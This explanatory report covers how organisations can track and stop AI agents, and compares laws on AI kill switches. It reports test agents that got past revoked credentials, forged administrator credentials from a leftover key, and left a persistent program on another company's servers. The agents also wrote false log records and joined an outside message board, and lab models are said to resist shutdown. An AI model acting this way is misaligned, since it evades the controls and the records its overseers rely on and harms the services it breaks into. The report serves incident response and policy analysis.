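Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public tip-off address to report a "security vulnerability". Staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. Mynavi News adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning the break-in. Altman may not have known about it at the time.

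The 30-day delay is harder to excuse than the 54 days, because OpenAI had to review what Information Age quotes as "billions" of evaluation and training runs to find the break-in, but then only needed to reach the right person. A company whose agents use outside websites should decide in advance who will warn a site's owner, how soon, and through which contact.

A list of the websites each agent visited would not have exposed this case, because a health statistics portal is an obvious place to research medical spending. A more useful warning sign is a series of refusals from a site followed by a successful request for a file the public cannot see. OpenAI could have looked for that pattern on the same day only if it had recorded the site's replies as well as its address.

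### What a register of agents holds

An agent register lists every agent that an organisation has started, with a separate entry for each run. The model inventory has one entry for each use of AI, which may cover thousands of runs. Suppose the furniture retailer adds an agent that settles claims for damaged deliveries by looking at customers' photos, ordering spare parts from a supplier and paying refunds.

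| Field | Invented entry | What a responder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Claims agent, run 48213 | Find its actions in every log |
| Owner | Head of customer service, with a telephone number | Ask whether the behaviour is normal |
| Task | Settle the claim for a cracked table, order 7719 | See that a request about another order is out of bounds |
| Tools | Photo viewer, parts orders, refunds to $50 | List the systems it may have changed |
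| Credentials | Payment token P-48213, parts token S-48213 | Revoke these two and no others |
| Spending limit | $2 of model use, $50 of refunds | Know the most it should have cost |
| Started by | Claims dispatcher, run 48102 | Find related agents |

The program that launches agents should write the entry and block any launch without one. Agents that employees start elsewhere will be missing from the register, so the retailer still has to search for unapproved tools. The entry holds only the labels of the credentials, because a thief could use any working passwords stored in the register.

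The program that launches an agent has to assign its identity. The July agents chose their own names, often from their tasks. METR at first took one name, PHASEONE, for a phase of a project, and learned on its third visit that it was an agent's name. Each agent also needs its own credentials, so that its identity appears in the logs of the services it uses.

A spending limit controls the bill and also gives an agent with an impossible task less time to look for ways round the rules. OpenAI found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the message board. It also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. A low limit will also cut off some agents that would have finished honestly, so the retailer could let the owner raise it for a single run.

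The **started by** field lets staff stop an agent along with all the agents that descend from it. If run 48213 has started run 48220, a search for "started by 48213" finds run 48220, and a further search finds any agents that 48220 has started. But the field would not have shown the July agents that took assignments from strangers on the board. To trace those, the retailer needs to send messages between agents through a channel that it records, and block all other channels.

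The register should also record when and why each run ended. METR found that a large share of the July agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, during the attack, but could not determine why.

Agents must not be able to edit the register or the logs behind it. METR found that agents had created at least one false record of a command or its result in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the false records it found were small tests of the technique, but a responder could not safely rely on records that an agent can rewrite.

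### Stopping an agent without its cooperation

The simplest way to stop an agent is to send it a message telling it to stop, but this works only if the agent reads the message and complies. In laboratory experiments, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects a drive to keep running or confusion over conflicting instructions. An organisation does not need to settle that dispute if its shutoff controls act on the systems around the agent.

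**Revoking an agent's credentials** lets it continue harmless work, but covers only the credentials that staff know about. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, and agents in the resumed tests reached the internet by another route within three days. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a leftover signing key, which the package service used to recognise valid administrators, and made themselves new credentials. After a break-in, staff therefore have to replace both the credentials and the keys that create them, and ask other companies to revoke anything the agent took from them.

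**Cutting network access.** Staff block all connections from the machines where agents run. On 20 July OpenAI at first denied its research workloads any outgoing access. A network block works even when nobody knows which credentials an agent holds. It has to cover internal services too, because the July agents had no direct internet connection and reached the internet through an internal service. As with the refund tool, a sudden cut can leave a payment half finished, so someone has to check for incomplete payments afterwards.

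Staff should halt the scheduler, the program that decides which agents start, when and on which machines, before they stop the agents. Otherwise it may treat the stopped agents as failed jobs and start them again. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked new ones by the next day. By 23 July it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that had seen little use. A register that records each run's model would have let staff look for this version on the first day.

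These three controls require a person to notice a problem and act. Under the fourth, an agent loses its access unless something keeps granting it.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

Suppose the claims agent's permission to pay refunds lasts 15 minutes. A control program renews it every 10 minutes, as long as the agent's register entry is open and the agent is within its spending limit. Staff stop the agent by closing the entry. If the last renewal was at 14:00 and they close the entry at 14:03, the permission ends at 14:15.

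time left = 15 minutes − time since the last renewal

The agent therefore keeps the permission for 5 to 15 minutes, or 10 on average. If it can pay at most two $50 refunds a minute, it can pay out no more than 2 × $50 × 15 = $1,500 after staff close the entry. A $50 spending limit that the payment system enforces would stop it far sooner.

The bound does not depend on the agent, and it holds even if staff cannot reach the machine the agent runs on. It does require the payment system to check the expiry time against its own clock, because an agent could ignore its own clock, and the control program to be the only source of new permissions. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents obtained tokens for the package service that were valid for a year, and the service issued them without checking who had requested them. Shortening the tokens to 15 minutes would have changed little, because the agents could have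 requested another one every 15 minutes.

After the attack, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommended short-lived credentials and giving each program only the access it needs. It describes these measures as older than the attack, which is true of expiring permissions generally. Expiring permissions are more valuable with agents because an agent can do so much in a few hours.

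The 15-minute bound covers one agent's use of one permission. The table shows what else might remain after staff close the claims agent's entry at 14:03.

| What the agent did before its permission ended | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordered 40 table tops from the supplier | The supplier ships them unless someone cancels |
| Emailed a customer to promise $500 | The retailer has to honour the promise or explain |
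| Started a two-hour export of customer records | It continues if the database checked the permission only at the start |
| Gave work to a second agent | The second agent continues on its own permission |
| Found a supplier's password in an old message | The password works until the supplier changes it |
| Left a program on the supplier's server | It runs until the supplier removes it |

The last row resembles the July attack. Agents left a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new instructions from a public page every five seconds. Shutting down every agent at OpenAI would have stopped new instructions but not removed the program. METR also describes agents that set up code to send information back to the board after their runs had ended.

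Expiry also does not limit the time before anyone notices a problem. The control program would have kept renewing the Medicare agent's permissions until its task ended, because nobody at OpenAI knew that anything was wrong. An organisation can limit how long such renewals continue by linking them to alerts. If OpenAI's control program had stopped all renewals once an alert had gone unanswered for 30 minutes, the permissions of the agents involved on 19 July would have ended by 12:48, almost two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But some of those agents could make their own administrator credentials, which expiry would not have affected, so OpenAI would also have had to cut their network access.

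Shorter permissions put a tighter limit on how long an agent can keep running after a shutoff, but they make the control program more critical. With 2,000 agents renewing every 10 minutes, the control program handles 200 renewals a minute. If permissions last one minute and the program renews them every 40 seconds, it handles 3,000, and a one-minute fault stops every agent, including those halfway through a payment. The retailer could use 15-minute permissions for reading orders and a single-use permission for each refund.

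### What OpenAI changed

In its August report, OpenAI says it is narrowing the network access of its research workloads and running high-risk code in more isolated machines. It is also building a tool, which it did not have in July, to halt tests by workload, agent or task. Responders could use such a tool quickly only if OpenAI records every agent's identity, workload and task.

The plan also extends automated monitoring of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. If the staff on call cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together these targets allow about an hour, compared with the five and a half hours on 19 July. OpenAI is also working on a system to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

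The new rule for what staff do when they are unsure may matter more than the faster alerts. On 27 June an alert reached the right people, who traced it to the right test and let it continue. Under the new rule they would have had to prove that the activity was harmless. The rule will interrupt some legitimate research, and if false alarms become frequent, staff may start to dismiss them too easily.

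OpenAI's evidence that the changes work comes from its own tests after the event. It reports that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after learning of the incident, and a new kind may be harder to recognise. In early experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public products. This is some evidence about those products, but OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards for tests of this kind. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the planned remedies and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, so its report does not confirm either.

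The Medicare case partly tests OpenAI's promise on 28 July to keep notifying the owners of services that its models had accessed. OpenAI learned about the portal two weeks later, and Services Australia received the email a month after that. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems, so other developers also need a quick way to warn owners.

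## Laws that require a way to stop an AI system

After the attack, OpenAI set its own target of about an hour for pausing suspicious agents. American bank examiners have asked about kill switches but have not required any. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop certain AI systems, although this duty does not apply yet. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

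### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. Others are part of products that safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The furniture retailer's assistant probably belongs to neither group, so the retailer could lawfully run it without a shutoff switch.

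Article 14 requires a provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state, but for an agent that pays refunds, it would presumably mean finishing or reversing any payment already under way. The provider has to enable this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it could argue that a particular system needs no stop button.

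Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Article 20 requires a provider whose system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

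Two duties in the Act produce something similar to an inventory, although it has no article on inventories. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. The documentation overlaps with an AI BOM because it covers the system's version, the origin of its training data, any pre-trained parts from other companies and the oversight measures. Authorities can get it on request, but the deployer's responders get only the instructions for use.

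Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database, with contact details, the system's purpose and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities must also register their own use, but private companies generally don't have to. The database will help people find out who makes a system, but often not where it is running. A private deployer that wants to suspend a system everywhere it runs still needs its own inventory.

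These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for products. An amending law, the Omnibus, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's note, gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those used in employment and education
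- 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products

SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the same dates for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 11, 14, 20 and 26. Article 49 is in Section 5, but it can have little effect before those dates because the rules that make a system high-risk are in Section 1.

### What SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model, whatever its use, if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million. It also applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost over $10 million.

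Before training began, the developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". That meant stopping three things:

- the training of the model
- the model itself, where the developer controlled it
- every derivative that the developer controlled, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software

Read literally, the definition of derivatives excluded fine-tuned copies that cost $10 million or less to make. This was probably a drafting error, but it would have let a developer keep its own low-cost copies running.

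The bill also required the developer to describe in detail when it would order a shutdown, guidance that Knight Capital's staff had lacked, and to publish a redacted copy of the plan. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. But the bill required only the ability to stop everything, not narrower controls such as withdrawing one tool.

### The objection from open-weight developers

The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, opposed an earlier version of the bill in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group said this version required a shutdown of all derivative models. It asked how a developer could do this after others had downloaded the model, and proposed limiting developers' duties to what they control. In June 2024 Meta, which publishes its model weights, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the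 Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California Senate Bill 1047, promised amendments, and the final text limits a shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer". Zoe Lofgren, a California member of Congress, still objected to kill switches in a letter that August. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example after an open release.

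The bill's text supports Wiener on this point, although "controlled" and "possession" are not quite the same, and the bill did not define control. If a developer's model runs on a customer's rented servers under a contract that lets the developer switch it off, the developer may control a copy that it does not possess.

Opponents also raised a concern about liability that the amendment did not address. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for what others did with them. Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI compared such liability to making the developer of a word processor promise that nobody would write a ransom note with it. SB 1047 did bar a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from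 a biological weapon.

The comparison is weak for harms on that scale, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. There is a good case for checking weights before release, since no one can recall them once they are downloaded. The opponents' worry about cost is more reasonable, because a developer can't foresee every use of a model, and smaller companies depend on models that larger companies give away.

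### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open* (2024). He objected to singling out the largest models because he thought a smaller one in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes him as agreeing that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

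A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It kept several parts of SB 1047, including published safety plans, incident reports to the state and protection for employees who raise concerns. It dropped the requirements for a shutdown capability and an annual audit, the ban on risky releases, and the duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, but must report an imminent danger of death or serious injury within 24 hours.

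SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but it doesn't require their plans to include a tested shutdown procedure.

### The bills of late 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress proposed several laws about stopping AI. None had passed by 26 November 2026.

The most detailed is the bill in the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It applies to companies that offer a model costing over $100 million to train as an online service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days to write rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

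- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The department would also have to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version, which makes the bill closer to GitLab's practice than SB 1047 was. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for not complying. The bill also calls for standards on how to shut a model down, but these would be voluntary and would come 90 days after the deadline for the rules.

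Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended in January. The bill probably would not have covered the attack that inspired it, a question the article also raises, because the agents were taking a test and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". It also applies to models that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The department could change by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, but not the definition of an incident.

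Republican senator John Kennedy tried on 16 September to fast-track his AI Emergency Button Act, which would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Rand Paul, another Republican senator, blocked it. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) quotes Paul asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". Paul offered a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because of the delay. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*.

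The Frontier Act, another House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act, also a House bill, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them, which would help an organisation keep an agent register.

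### Four hard cases

Suppose thousands of people have downloaded a powerful model, and someone then finds that it gives reliable help with attacks on water systems. SB 1047 would have made the developer stop only its own copies. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would also have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer used to train or run models, but only if that customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The rule would have missed a copy on one office server. The AI Act's requirements depend on how a model is used. An employer that builds a hiring tool on the model needs a way to stop that tool, but the Act doesn't require one for a person running the model at home. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only hosted services. A developer could add a remote switch to the software it supplies with the weights, but anyone could run the weights with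 other software.

A hospital has the opposite problem, because it can stop its tool easily but may hurt patients by doing so. In a hypothetical example, nurses miss 20 out of 100 cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, without a warning program and 5 with it. After a faulty update they miss 12, so turning the program off would still lead to more missed cases.

| What the hospital does | Missed cases per 100 |
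|---|---|
| Keeps the faulty version | 12 |
| Switches the tool off | 20 |
| Returns to the previous version | 5 |

Article 26 requires the hospital to suspend a system that presents a risk, with no express exception for a tool that is still safer than no tool. A regulator would probably accept a rollback, but the hospital should ask before an emergency. The "safe state" in Article 14 is more helpful. Nurses could mistake a blank screen for good news, so the tool should announce that it is off and tell them to resume manual checks. The provider can build the message, but the hospital needs enough nurses to do the checks. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider disruption to critical infrastructure, which might have covered a national hospital network but probably not one ward. If the tool is a medical device, Article 14 will probably not apply until August 2028.

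A recruitment firm that rents a model and builds its own program to rank applicants is both provider and deployer of that program under the AI Act. It can meet Article 14 by blocking its own requests to the model, but if the model itself is at fault, other firms will keep using it. Article 26 requires a deployer to warn the system's provider, which here is the recruitment firm itself, so the company that owns the model might hear nothing unless the authorities pass the warning on. SB 1047 would have put the shutdown duty on that company and none on the recruiter. Neither text gives the recruiter an emergency contact at the model company.

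When a provider withdraws a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, its customers lose the service even if they used it properly. The AI Act requires a provider that withdraws a faulty high-risk system to inform its deployers, but not to supply a replacement. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to notify users of an emergency order "to the extent practicable". The company could appeal within 48 hours, and the department would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force throughout, so customers could wait a week even if the appeal succeeded. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are at greater risk because they tend to depend on the same few models.

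### What the texts leave open

The table compares the three texts on points that decided how the earlier incidents went.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum time to stop | None | None; "promptly" | None |
| Duty to rehearse | None | None | None |
| Protection for people who depend on the system | Halt in a safe state | Weigh the risk to critical infrastructure | Notice to users; the department considers backups |
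| Conditions for restarting | System must meet the Act's requirements | None | None |
| Status | Applies from December 2027 and August 2028 | Vetoed | In committee |

Some of these gaps may close without new legislation. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to accompany the AI Act, and the department could set a time limit in its rules. SB 1047's auditors could have asked a developer to demonstrate its shutdown. But a company could comply with any of the three texts as written without ever testing its shutdown switch. By contrast, the trading rule that Knight broke required brokers to review their controls regularly.

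A single time limit for stopping every AI system would be a mistake, because one minute may be too slow for trading software and dangerously fast for a program that controls a ventilator. A better rule would require each company to state its own maximum stopping time, rehearse the stop on every route at least once a year, and record how long it took. Regulators could then challenge targets that were too generous and penalise companies that missed theirs. Rehearsals cost money and can interrupt a service, so the rule could exempt systems whose failure would do little harm.

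The bills also leave open who should decide to stop a system. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, which know their systems best but lose money when they stop them. Lieu and Moran would let the government order a stop as well. That reduces the conflict of interest, but officials might act on poor information, and the department must first find that a serious incident has occurred. The company's own staff will have to decide for at least the first hour.
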